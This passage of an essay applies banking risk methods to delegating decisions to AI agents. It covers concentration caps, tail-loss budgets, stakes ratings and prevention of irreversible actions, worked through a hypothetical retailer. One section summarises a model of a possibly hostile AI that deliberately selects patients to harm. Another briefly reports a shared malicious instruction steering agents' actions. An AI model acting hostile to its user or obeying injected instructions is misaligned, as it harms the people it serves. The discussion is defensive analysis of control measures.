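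*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pricing problem by designing only the payment arrangements. For an ordinary task, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until someone verifies the work. If the agent needs control of the customer's money before anyone can check the result, the customer can also buy protection from an underwriter, who may require the agent's provider to post collateral. The underwriter must estimate the risk itself, and the paper's simulation takes the risk parameters as given.

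Escrow and collateral are useful even without a good estimate, because they limit the loss from any one task. The retailer could require the agent's provider to post collateral for each supplier payment. If the provider used one shared pool of collateral for thousands of payments, a fault that affected many of them could exhaust the pool, as it could exhaust an insurer's reserve.

### Disclosure, reserves and the correlation problem

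Insurers have sometimes solved their data problem by pooling records. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up a project that collected confidential claims, looked for causes and recommended safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Other medical advances make it hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to the project. These deaths are mostly independent of one another, so the example supports pooling records to reduce the average error rate but provides little evidence about shared faults.

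Companies have good reasons to keep their failures private, so voluntary pooling probably won't be enough. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on rules for cyberattacks. The EU's AI Act already requires some incident reports, but much of that data will go only to the authorities.

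Liability insurance can also discourage reporting. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could deny cover to executives on the basis of safety issues reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. He meant this as a way to enforce the agreement, but it would also give executives a reason to keep such issues out of the record. Banks have less choice about reporting, because the Basel rules require those above a certain size to publish their annual operational losses for the past ten years.

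The record also supports expressing risk in money over a stated period. Letter ratings worked less well as a common unit because investors treated an AAA mortgage tranche like an AAA corporate bond, although the tranche was much more likely to fail in a severe recession. Reserves are useful even when a forecast is wrong, since they can cover a loss that nobody predicted. Reserves were too small in 2008, partly because banks had to hold so little capital against AAA securities.

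Estimating correlation from calm periods has the worst record, and regulators now largely avoid it. They prescribe the correlation for loans. For trading, they use a stressed period and allow only half the diversification benefit. Their formula for operational losses leaves correlation out. A retailer with a year of records and no bad update should also start from a cautious assumed correlation. It could raise that figure if its records show more clustering, but a quiet year would be a poor reason to lower it.

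## Concentration limits and risk budgets across decision types

Bank supervisors also guard against shared failures by capping how much a bank may lend to any one borrower, a rule that needs no estimate of correlation. The Basel standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, limits a bank's exposure to a single borrower to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses while the bank keeps operating. The cap falls to 15% when one globally important bank lends to another. The Basel Committee classes an exposure as large if it is at least 10% of Tier 1 capital.

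The cap applies however safe the borrower looks. *Large Exposures Framework*, an online reference page from Open Risk Manual, describes it as a "model free" backstop to the ordinary capital rules, meant to ensure that a bank would survive the sudden failure of any one borrower. Because the cap needs no model, it is attractive to a retailer that has a year of records and no good estimate of its latent correlation.

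### Connected borrowers and connected decisions

A bank could get around the cap by lending to ten subsidiaries of one company, so the rule adds up loans to connected borrowers. The Bank for International Settlements counts borrowers as connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would cause trouble at the other.

Investment funds and securitisations need a further test, because two of them may share only a firm that services both. The law firm Chapman and Cutler explains that banks must look for such third parties, such as a fund manager or a provider of emergency cash, and treat all investments that depend on the same one as a single exposure. This is the closest parallel to a shared base model.

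By the same reasoning, decision classes are connected if they share a base model, a prompt template, a data source or a tool. Suppose the retailer could lose $40 million without endangering the business, so a 25% cap is $10 million. Staff still handle half of its refunds, and it has delegated the other half to AI, along with four other decision classes.

| Decision class | Monthly exposure | Base model | Prompt template | Data source | Tool |
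|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $10 million | A | Customer service | Supplier file | Payments |
| Discount vouchers | $2 million | A | Customer service | Customer records | Vouchers |
| Supplier payments | $5 million | A | Finance | Supplier file | Payments |
| Stock orders | $6 million | B | Purchasing | Supplier file | Ordering |
| Price cuts | $4 million | B | Pricing | Sales records | Website |

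No class exceeds $10 million, so all five would meet a $10 million cap applied by class. If the same cap applied to each shared component, the supplier file ($21 million of exposure), model A ($17 million), the payments tool ($15 million) and the customer-service template ($12 million) would exceed it. Only model B, at exactly $10 million, would stay within it.

The largest concentration in this register is a data file, which a review of AI vendors would miss. Moving supplier payments to model B would cut the exposure to model A to $12 million, but it would raise the exposure to model B to $15 million and leave the exposure to the supplier file unchanged. No split of the five classes between the two models can meet the cap, because the classes total $27 million and the cap allows only $20 million across two models. The retailer has to delegate less, add a third model or reduce its exposures.

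The retailer can reduce these exposures by finding faults sooner, because the exposure on a stream of decisions, unlike that on a loan, grows each day a fault runs. If the retailer could reliably stop a model fault within ten days, the exposure through model A would be about $5.7 million instead of $17 million. A fault in the supplier file that took 21 days to surface would still put $14.7 million at risk. The period in the register should therefore be the time the retailer needs to stop a fault, and the retailer should measure that time in a drill before relying on it.

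Two decision classes can also be connected through a third. Refunds and price cuts have no component in common, but refunds and stock orders use the same supplier file, and stock orders and price cuts use the same model. If the retailer counted every such chain as a connection, all five classes would form one group and the cap would limit all delegation. Capping each shared component separately avoids this. A chain should count only when one class's wrong output becomes another's input, which is equivalent to one borrower's trouble spreading to the next.

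### Dividing the tail loss among classes

A cap shows whether too much depends on one component, but not how much each class adds to the total tail loss. Banks have a standard method for that, which the Delegation Risk Framework's *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* describes along with several alternatives. It relies on a theorem of Euler's. If doubling the size of every class doubles the total risk R, then

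R = x₁ · ∂R/∂x₁ + x₂ · ∂R/∂x₂ + …

where xᵢ is the size of class i and ∂R/∂xᵢ is the rate at which total risk rises as that class grows. Each term is one class's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the total.

For expected shortfall, a class's contribution is its average loss in the months that are worst for the organisation as a whole. The next example combines the full refund class from earlier, with its thousand months of losses, and supplier payments on the same model.

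| Months out of 1,000 | Refund loss | Supplier-payment loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a faulty model update | $6 million | $0.4 million | $6.4 million |
| 5 with forged bank details | $0.1 million | $2 million | $2.1 million |
| 15 with other refund trouble | $1 million | 0 | $1 million |
| 975 ordinary | $0.1 million | 0 | $0.1 million |

The worst ten months are those in the first two rows, and their average loss, the 99% expected shortfall, is $4.25 million. Refunds lose $3.05 million on average in those months and supplier payments lose $1.2 million. Supplier payments therefore account for 28% of the tail loss but only 8% of the expected loss. If the risk budget were divided in proportion to expected loss, supplier payments would get far too little attention.

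The retailer can also use the contribution to predict the effect of small changes, but not large ones. If it delegated 10% more supplier payments, its expected shortfall would rise by 10% of $1.2 million, or $120,000. If it stopped delegating supplier payments, the expected shortfall would fall by only $0.75 million, because other months with refund losses would move into the worst ten. To decide whether to delegate a class at all, the retailer should calculate the tail loss with and without it.

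These before-and-after differences depend on the order in which the retailer adds classes, and they don't add up to the total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages them over every possible order, and here it assigns $0.975 million of the risk to supplier payments. It requires calculating the tail loss for every combination of classes. Five classes have only 32 combinations, but the Delegation Risk Framework puts the practical limit at about 25 classes.

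Refunds and supplier payments share a factor because both depend on abilities that come from the base model, even though one task is to read complaints and the other is to match invoices with orders. An update that confuses the day and the month in a date could make the refund agent accept late returns and make the payment agent pay invoices early or twice. The losses need not be equal, and in the table the update costs fifteen times as much in refunds as in supplier payments.

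Suppose the retailer moves supplier payments to a model with its own equally rare fault. The $0.4 million losses on supplier payments then occur in months when refunds are normal, and the months with these losses are no longer among the worst ten. The expected shortfall of supplier payments on their own stays at $1.2 million, but their contribution to the total expected shortfall drops to $1 million. Sharing a model had therefore added $200,000 to the total.

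All of this depends on correctly predicting which losses will coincide. Risk-parity funds divide their money so that each type of investment contributes equally to total risk, and many of them relied on bonds rising when shares fell. In March 2020 both fell together, and the funds lost between 13% and 43%, according to the same page. The contributions also stop adding up to the total risk when risk grows faster than size, as it does if extra decisions overwhelm the reviewers. I would use Euler contributions to identify the sources of tail risk, and set the hard limits as caps on each component.

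### Harms without a common unit

The calculation so far works because every loss is in dollars, but agents can also cause other kinds of harm. An agent that answers customers' emails can leak their records, and one that gives advice on medicines can injure the people it advises. Nagaraj and Lee argue that any exchange rate between such harms depends on a value judgement, which is hidden when the rate appears in the calculation as a constant.

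A single score needs a constant that converts one kind of harm into another. Suppose that in its worst 1% of months a retailer's email agent loses $0.1 million and leaks 2,000 customer records, while its refund agent loses $3.5 million and leaks none. If the retailer counts a leaked record as $100, the email agent scores $0.3 million and looks much safer than the refund agent. At $2,000 a record, it scores $4.1 million and looks worse. An organisation that uses a score should at least publish the rate at which its ranking changes, which here is $1,700 a record.

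Separate limits avoid the conversion. The retailer might allow a tail loss of up to $5 million and 1,000 leaked records, but no serious injuries. The email agent would then exceed the limit on records, however little money it loses. Setting the limits still requires a value judgement, but managers can see it and debate each limit separately. Separate limits can't rank two arrangements that both meet them. Caps by component are easy to apply here too, since the retailer can count the records that depend on one model just as it counts the dollars.

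Nagaraj and Lee's measure gives the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the deployment acceptable, rather than a single number. They borrow the mathematics from markets with several reserve assets that investors can't freely exchange for one another, because safeguards such as hours of review and backup copies aren't interchangeable either.

Suppose an agent could lose $6 million and leak 5,000 records in a bad month, and the limits are $2 million and 1,500 records.

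| Safeguards | Money lost | Records leaked | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review stops 70% of errors | $1.8 million | 1,500 | Yes |
| Review stops 40%, and staff recover half of the remaining money | $1.8 million | 3,000 | No |
| As above, and the agent has no access to records | $1.8 million | 0 | Yes |

The first two rows are equally good financially, but recovery doesn't help with a leaked record. Under a single score, the second row might have passed because of its good financial result. The first row would also fail under Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action.

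This approach is hard to use in practice because managers can't add up sets across departments or chart them, and somebody still has to choose the limits that define "acceptable". It is most useful for designing a single deployment, when deciding which safeguards to buy.

### Budgets that software could enforce

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes enforcing limits with software that checks each action against a running total before the action takes effect. When an agent proposes an action, the software estimates the 95th percentile of the loss that would remain after any recovery (the 95% value at risk). It reserves that amount in three accounts, for the agent, its workflow and the organisation. If any account would go over its budget, the software refuses the action or passes it to a person.

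The software, not the agent, sets the charge for each action. It identifies the type of action from the tool the agent calls, and applies the highest matching rate if it doesn't recognise the action. An attacker can't lower the charge by splitting one large order into many small ones, because the charge depends on value and not on the number of orders.

Mohammadi tested the design on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. A supplier's price alert prompted every agent to try to buy at once. With only the individual limits, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 with 1,000 agents. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the tolerance, but the company lost business. The budget let through only 14% of the orders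 that the alert prompted, and agents could buy little more until the next period began. A circuit breaker that halted all buying once losses reached the limit did worse than the shared budget, with losses reaching 2.2 times the limit when they were detected late.

The budget handles correlation well when many agents act at once, because the running total rises and the software stops them, whatever made them act. It fails when a shared cause makes each action lose more than the amount reserved for it. A $15,000 order reserves $7,800, so the budget allows about 32 orders. Normally the company recovers 75% of an order's value, so 32 orders lose about $120,000. If the same event that triggers the buying also cuts recovery to 25%, they lose $360,000. In the simulation, such a drop in recovery pushed losses over the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still showed the company within budget.

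Mohammadi attributes this to charges that assume independence, but the explanation seems incomplete, because adding up 95th percentiles already allows for perfectly correlated losses. The budget failed because recovery became worse for every order, so even an average loss exceeded the charge. The remedy is to calculate charges from a stressed period, as banks now do for trading. Repricing during the event came too late unless it was almost immediate. With a delay of five steps in a burst of 50, 39% of runs still went over the limit.

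The evidence from real agents is more limited. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that agents given the same task tended to take the same external action. This is expected, since a task that calls for a refund should produce one, and it doesn't show that agents make the same mistakes. A more relevant finding is that a single malicious instruction in a shared resource led to the same external action in 84% of runs on average, even though the agents were working on different tasks. The paper also defines separate budgets for different harms but doesn't test them.

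The Delegation Risk Framework's monthly budget doesn't account for correlation, since it adds up expected losses and contains no information about the tail. The framework's page on finance warns that correlations break down under stress and recommends expected shortfall, which would be a better basis for the budget.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the budget by cause instead of by task. Their system watches an AI system's inputs and actions, infers how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model, and intervenes when any of the three exceeds its share. The total is

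risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

A budget for the model itself resembles the cap on model A in the register. But Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which again leaves out tail risk. They also count any interaction between components, such as a new model misreading an old data file, under one component or another, depending on how the user calibrates the system. And the budget covers only one AI system at a time. If the retailer gave each of its five classes a separate model budget, all five could be within their limits on the day a fault in model A hit three of them. Banerjee and Raju's system would need one shared account for each base model, like the organisation-wide account in Mohammadi's design.

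### Capping an AI that might be hostile

These budgets treat errors as accidents or as the work of outsiders. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be working against its user. In their model, a hospital lets an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. The AI either fully shares the hospital's aims or fully opposes them, and the hospital can't tell which. The hospital knows only what share of each age group would benefit from the treatment. Its main safeguard is to fix how many patients in each group the AI must treat.

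Suppose a treatment would help 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients over 75 and harm the other 900. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0. If the hospital lets the AI treat exactly 100 patients, a friendly AI picks the 100 who will benefit and scores +100, while a hostile one picks 100 who will be harmed and scores −100. If the hospital doesn't fix the number, a hostile AI could treat all 900 patients who would be harmed and score −900.

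Without the AI, the hospital would treat everyone in a group of 1,000 patients aged 40 to 75, of whom 700 would benefit, and score +400. If it delegates 700 treatments, a friendly AI scores +700. A hostile one has to help 400 patients to fill the quota, so it still scores +100. Delegating could therefore raise or lower the hospital's score by 300. Fudenberg and Liang prove more generally that, as long as the AI's information could be perfectly revealing, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

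The hospital can improve the trade-off by restricting what the AI sees. For patients over 75, it should withhold data that might reveal whom the treatment would certainly harm, because a hostile AI would use that data to choose victims, but it should keep supplying data that might reveal who would certainly benefit. Even with these restrictions, the hospital should delegate decisions for fewer groups as it puts more weight on the worst case. The paper's formulas imply that it should stop using the AI for patients over 75 once the worst case carries more than 56% of the weight, and for patients aged 40 to 75 once it carries more than 71%. For patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 52% would benefit, the threshold is 96% because the hospital's own information about this group is close to useless.

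Hostility is a common factor because the AI is either friendly in every group or hostile in every group. The worst cases therefore add up, and delegating more groups brings no diversification. This supports summing exposures across all the classes that depend on one AI model. However, this analysis leaves out partly misaligned systems and gives the hospital no chance to learn from early results. Fixing the number of approvals would also do little to protect refunds. If 900,000 of a million requests are valid and the retailer fixes approvals at 900,000, a hostile AI could still pay all 100,000 invalid requests and refuse as many valid ones.

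### One model or several

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the tail risk of a shared model, and that organisations have to limit their dependence on any one base model in advance. The case against such limits comes partly from a dispute about fairness. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the common worry that if all employers used one hiring algorithm, it would reject the same people everywhere.

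They answer that the number of jobs stays the same, so one algorithm leaves as many people without work as several would. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate is left out either way, and if the rankings are random, each has a one in three chance of being left out under both systems. They also reject the objection that a single algorithm deprives people of control over their prospects, because using several algorithms favors people who have the resources to make many applications.

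Hedden and Raghavan take the argument from information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together contain more information than one of similar quality, and in simulations they led to better hires. But a single algorithm that averaged all the others did better still. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose, though they admit that such averaging may be impractical.

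Their main argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so it doesn't apply to the retailer's tail loss, where the number of wrong refunds can grow. A bad update can raise wrong refunds from 5,000 a month to 300,000, and nothing in the market limits the total. They mention the comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop, and rightly ask for more than an analogy. But they compare the average quality of decisions and never estimate the loss from one shared fault. The retailer can accept their argument about hiring and still cap its exposure to one model.

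Accuracy is a stronger reason for caution. Suppose model A is wrong on 1% of refunds and the best alternative, model B, on 1.5%. Sending half of the million refunds to model B raises the expected loss from $200,000 to $250,000 a month. Suppose also that each model has a 0.5% chance per month of a fault that makes 30% of its decisions wrong for the whole month. Over 200 months, the retailer should expect one $6 million fault if it uses only model A, or two $3 million faults if it splits the work. Splitting the work would also add $10 million in expected losses from ordinary errors over that period.

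That is a poor bargain unless a single $6 million loss would threaten the business. Stopping the fault within ten days would limit the loss to $2 million without a second model. If the two models had similar error rates, with model B's at 1.1%, the extra cost over 200 months would fall to $2 million, which a cautious firm might pay. Even then, the split helps only if the models' faults are separate, and the benchmark experiments found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The split also does not reduce concentration in the supplier file.

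A smaller split might serve the retailer better. Hedden and Raghavan's most persuasive objection to a single algorithm is that it can stop people from discovering better options, because nobody tries the ones it ranks low. A retailer that uses only model A never learns how well model B would handle its refunds. Sending 5% of requests to model B would cost about $5,000 a month in extra errors at the 1.5% rate. The retailer could then compare 50,000 of model B's decisions a month with model A's, and staff would already have used the replacement when model A has to be switched off.

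## Could portfolio measures replace stakes ratings?

Caps and budgets limit how much the retailer may delegate, but they don't determine which decisions it should hand over first. By a stakes rating, the retailer would start with decisions where a single mistake does little harm and is reversible. Portfolio measures can support the opposite order for the same decisions, so the retailer needs to know which of the two to follow.

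### How two rating systems grade a decision

Canada's federal departments must rate an automated system before using it to make or support administrative decisions about clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a system scores at least 80% of the safeguard points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into, from little or no impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (above 75%).

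Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, accountability and testing.

Because the level depends on a total, high stakes alone don't guarantee a high level. The questions about impact are worth 52 points and the question about the type of decision is worth 8. A system with the maximum on all of these and zero elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero elsewhere, but the example shows how much low scores on other matters, such as the source of the data, can lower the level of a high-stakes system. The instructions also tell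 officials to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, whereas bank regulators do roughly the reverse when they don't know a correlation.

The number of decisions hardly counts in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of questions on whether a decision's effects are reversible, how long they could last, and how strongly they could affect people's rights, health and economic interests. Officials also state what share of clients the system will cover, so they could answer "100%" for a programme with 200 clients or one with 5 million. None of the risk questions covers the number of decisions or whether other systems run on the same model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat mentions high volume only as a reason to review an assessment more often.

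The process around a rating can still catch a fault that many decisions share. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage benefit claims put the tool at Level I, with a score of 30, under an older version of the questionnaire. Staff nevertheless check a random sample of the claims where they expect no change in benefits. If the tool made the same mistake in thousands of claims, those checks would probably reveal it.

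*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegating tasks to AI agents and people. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including *criticality* (how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong) and *reversibility* (how far its effects can be undone). Deleting a database or sending an external email calls for stricter limits on authority than drafting an email.

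The list of eleven includes neither the number of times an agent performs the task nor its reliance on a shared model. Tomašev and colleagues discuss two related problems separately: how many agents one person can oversee, and how a misunderstanding can spread along a chain of agents that each comply without question. Their list does include *verifiability*, the ease of checking a result, which portfolio calculations often leave out even though it affects how long a fault continues.

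### Three decision classes in one month

A hypothetical retailer could delegate refunds, supplier contracts and large, irrevocable payments to AI. Based on criticality and reversibility, it would delegate refunds first, contracts second and the payments last. The table adds the portfolio figures for one month. In the initial case, only refund errors are correlated.

| | Refunds | Contracts | Irrevocable payments |
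|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Loss from one error | $20 | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Latent correlation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | $20 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 99% value at risk | $1.5 million | $300,000 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $2.1 million | $328,000 | $1.0 million |

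For refunds, the single-factor formula gives an error rate of 7.5% at the 99% level and an average of about 10.5% in the months beyond it. For contracts, the retailer expects two errors a month. It has five or fewer in 98.4% of months and six or fewer in 99.6%, so the 99% value at risk is six contracts, or $300,000. The worst 1% of months average 6.56 wrong contracts.

At least one payment goes wrong in only 0.5% of months. This is below the 1% cutoff, so the value at risk is zero. All of the losses fall within the worst 1% of months, and dividing the expected loss of $10,000 by 1% gives an expected shortfall of $1 million.

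If the retailer delegates the class with the lowest figure first, each measure produces a different order from the stakes rating.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes rating | Refunds | Contracts | Payments |
| Exposure | Contracts | Refunds | Payments |
| Expected loss | Payments | Contracts | Refunds |
| 99% value at risk | Payments | Contracts | Refunds |
| 99% expected shortfall | Contracts | Payments | Refunds |

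Value at risk ranks the irrevocable $2 million payments as the safest to delegate because their failures are too rare to affect the measure. But at the 99.9% confidence level, their value at risk rises from zero to $2 million, and they rank behind contracts, whose value at risk is $400,000. A measure that moves a class of decisions from harmless to dangerous when the confidence level changes is a poor guide to what to delegate. Expected shortfall is the only serious alternative to the stakes rating.

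Yet the order by expected shortfall depends heavily on the correlation.

| Latent correlation | Refunds | Contracts | Payments | Order, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every class | $0.2 million | $0.33 million | $1.0 million | Refunds, contracts, payments |
| 0.05 for refunds only | $0.8 million | $0.33 million | $1.0 million | Contracts, refunds, payments |
| 0.2 for refunds only | $2.1 million | $0.33 million | $1.0 million | Contracts, payments, refunds |
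| 0.2 in every class | $2.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.0 million | Payments, contracts, refunds |

When errors are independent, expected shortfall and the stakes rating give the same ranking. Refunds have a larger expected shortfall than contracts once the latent correlation between refund errors exceeds about 0.005. At that correlation, the average refund error rate in the worst 1% of months is about 1.6%, and 1.6% of $20 million is $320,000. The expected shortfall for refunds overtakes that for payments at a latent correlation of about 0.08.

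The last row shows a problem with relying on expected shortfall alone. If the three classes run on one base model, we have little reason to assume that only the refunds have correlated errors. Giving contracts the same correlation more than triples their tail loss. The figure for payments stays at $1 million, since all their losses were already in the worst 1% of months. A retailer relying on expected shortfall would then begin with the decisions that nobody can undo.

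### The case for replacing ratings

A low stakes rating is a good reason to delegate a million decisions only if their errors are nearly independent. With a latent correlation of 0.005, the monthly refund error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points and usually stay between 0.6% and 1.4%. Fairly small faults can cause that much variation. The routing bug in Anthropic's service initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so if half of the affected refund decisions had been wrong, the error rate would have risen by 0.4 percentage points. Very little clustering is therefore enough to make refunds riskier than contracts whose errors are independent.

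Limits that apply to one decision at a time have the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee examine a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions. Even if the limit stays the same, the number of events it permits rises from 10 a year at 10,000 annual sessions to 1,000 a year at a million.

With a million sessions a year, the organisation would need a limit of one event in a million per session to expect no more than one event a year. To keep the chance of any event in the year to 1%, it would need a limit of about one in 100 million. Confirming with 95% confidence that the system met that limit would take about 300 million test sessions without a failure. A grade for one decision does not reflect this need for a stricter limit, because it stays the same when the number of decisions grows a hundredfold.

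Someone rating a single Robodebt demand for about 4,000 Australian dollars might well have called it moderate and reversible, but every debt based on averaging contained the same mistake.

### The case against

A system can be rated before it has made any decisions. Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. A portfolio measure requires an error rate and a correlation, and a new class of decisions has no record from which to estimate them.

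Confirming an error rate below 0.01% for the irrevocable payments would take about 30,000 payments without a mistake, or 50 years at 50 a month. After a year and 600 correct payments, the retailer could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.5%. At 0.5%, the 99% expected shortfall would be about $4.4 million instead of $1 million, and payments would rank last. Their favourable place in some of the rankings depends on an error rate that the retailer can't verify within the life of the system.

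The figures also depend on how the retailer divides decisions into classes. If it splits the refunds by region into ten classes of 100,000, each has an expected shortfall of about $210,000 and comes ahead of contracts. Together the ten still have an expected shortfall of $2.1 million, because their bad months coincide. Splitting a class doesn't change its stakes rating. The retailer can partly fix the problem by calculating the *marginal expected shortfall*, the amount that a class, or part of one, would add to the total for everything already delegated.

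Averages can hide who bears the harm. Suppose 2% of customers write in a language the model handles badly, and it gets 20% of their requests wrong. If it gets 0.6% of all other requests wrong, the average is still about 1% and the retailer's tail loss may look no different, but this small group suffers about 40% of the errors. If many of those errors are refusals of valid refunds, the retailer saves money. The Canadian questionnaire handles this better because officials have to say whether some clients will suffer the most significant negative effects and whether they have tested the system for different groups.

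Finally, a reserve can't repair some harms, such as a leak of medical records. Nagaraj and Lee count irrevocable payments among these harms, which seems too strict for a retailer that can afford to lose $2 million. A rating should therefore distinguish irreversible actions whose losses are affordable from actions whose harm money can't repair.

### When prevention is necessary

Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of review or recovery is enough for some classes. Their theorem divides an agent's losses into ordinary losses, which review and recovery can reduce, and losses from an irreversible type of action, which by assumption they cannot reduce. *Prevention* means making the action impossible for the agent, for example by withholding the permission it needs.

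Suppose the organisation prevents nothing but can buy unlimited review and recovery. The ordinary losses can then fall as close to zero as it likes, but the irreversible losses stay the same. If each irreversible event costs at least θ, and the chance of an event in the period is p, then

lowest achievable expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1−τ))

where τ is the confidence level and p/(1−τ), as in the common-shock theorem, is the share of the worst periods that contain an event, which can't exceed 1. If the right-hand side is above the organisation's limit, more spending on review and recovery can't bring the system within the limit, and some prevention is necessary. The organisation can work this out before it has built anything, provided that it can estimate θ and p.

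In Nagaraj and Lee's example, an irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions under the worst attack they consider. By their theorem, the 99% expected shortfall is at least about $30,000 per session. Their simulation gives $148,000, because most of the transfers are larger than the minimum. The organisation's limit on expected shortfall is $2,500. In the cheapest arrangement that meets all its limits, the organisation prevents 99% of the irreversible losses, even though Nagaraj and Lee assume that a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review. A separate limit of one irreversible event in 1,000 sessions would have required preventing only 90%, so the limit on expected shortfall was stricter.

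For the retailer's irrevocable payments, θ is $2 million and p is 0.5% a month, so the minimum is about $1 million. For a limit of $500,000, the retailer would have to take away the agent's permission to make about half of these payments.

If a person must approve each payment before it leaves and stops a fraction q of the wrong ones, the theorem's minimum falls to (1−q) times its former value. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong payments would lower the retailer's minimum to $500,000 without any prevention. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, review would have to catch over 98% of the wrong transfers to reduce $148,000 to $2,500, so prevention would remain the more realistic choice.

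Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and describe the result as a claim about how an organisation arranges its controls rather than a universal law. The theorem is most useful as a reason to ask exactly when a person could still stop each irreversible action.

The retailer would also have trouble estimating q. With 50 payments a month and an error rate of 0.01%, a reviewer would see a wrong payment about once in 17 years. Someone who has approved thousands of correct payments may stop looking closely. The retailer could add test payments with deliberate errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as long as software blocks any the reviewer approves.

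### Combining the two

Nagaraj and Lee propose using both ratings and portfolio limits. They would rate each agent by how many steps it takes between human checks, how reversible its actions are and how far a failure would reach, and set limits for each session and for the whole fleet.

A combined rule for the retailer could have three parts:

1. A stakes rating excludes severe irreversible actions, or lets the AI prepare them while a person approves each one before it takes effect.
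2. Marginal expected shortfall puts the remaining classes in order, starting with the smallest.
3. Limits on the tail loss and on each shared component determine how quickly delegation grows.

The rating has to reflect severity as well as reversibility. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, but a retailer that required approval for every email would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

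Testing the rule requires an estimate of what the retailer gains by delegating, because the retailer forgoes that gain each month it waits. The next table assumes that delegation saves $3 of staff time per refund and $1,000 per contract or payment. For simplicity, it also assumes that the AI costs nothing to run and that staff make no mistakes.

| | Refunds | Contracts | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
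| Staff cost saved per month | $3.0 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Net benefit after expected loss | $2.8 million | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $2.1 million | $328,000 | $1.0 million |
| Monthly net benefit per dollar of expected shortfall | $1.33 | $0.30 | $0.04 |

The first part of the rule works well here. Excluding the payments would cost the retailer their net benefit of $40,000 a month. If a person instead spends $200 of time checking each payment and stops 80% of the wrong ones, the net benefit falls only to $38,000, while the expected shortfall falls from $1 million to $200,000. If the approver caught nothing, the net benefit would still be $30,000, but the expected shortfall would return to $1 million.

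The second part puts the decisions in a bad order. Contracts have the smaller expected shortfall, so they would be delegated first and refunds would wait. Each month of waiting would cost the retailer $2.8 million in lost benefit, which is more than refunds would lose on average in the worst 1% of months. Refunds look dangerous mainly because there are so many of them, which is also why delegating them is worth so much.

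Ranking the classes by net benefit per dollar of tail loss fixes this and puts refunds first, as the stakes rating does. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the expected shortfall of refunds would rise to about $6.9 million and their benefit per dollar would fall to 41 cents, still more than the 30 cents for contracts. This ranking is much less sensitive to the correlation than a ranking by tail loss alone, but it depends on the assumed savings. If delegation saved only 50 cents per refund, the net benefit would be $300,000 a month, or 14 cents per dollar of tail loss at a latent correlation of 0.2, and contracts would come first.

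The correlation still strongly affects the third part, the pace. If the retailer limits its 99% expected shortfall to $1 million during the first year, it could delegate all of its refunds immediately with a latent correlation of 0.05, about 475,000 a month with 0.2, and only about 145,000 a month with 0.6. A retailer that can't rule out 0.6 would start with 145,000 a month, giving up about $2.4 million a month in net benefit.

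The limit may not be worth that cost. Without it, and with a correlation of 0.6, refund losses would average about $6.9 million in the worst 1% of months. A retailer that could survive such a month should probably set a higher limit. Managers still have to make this choice, but the calculation shows them what their chosen limit costs, which a stakes rating doesn't.

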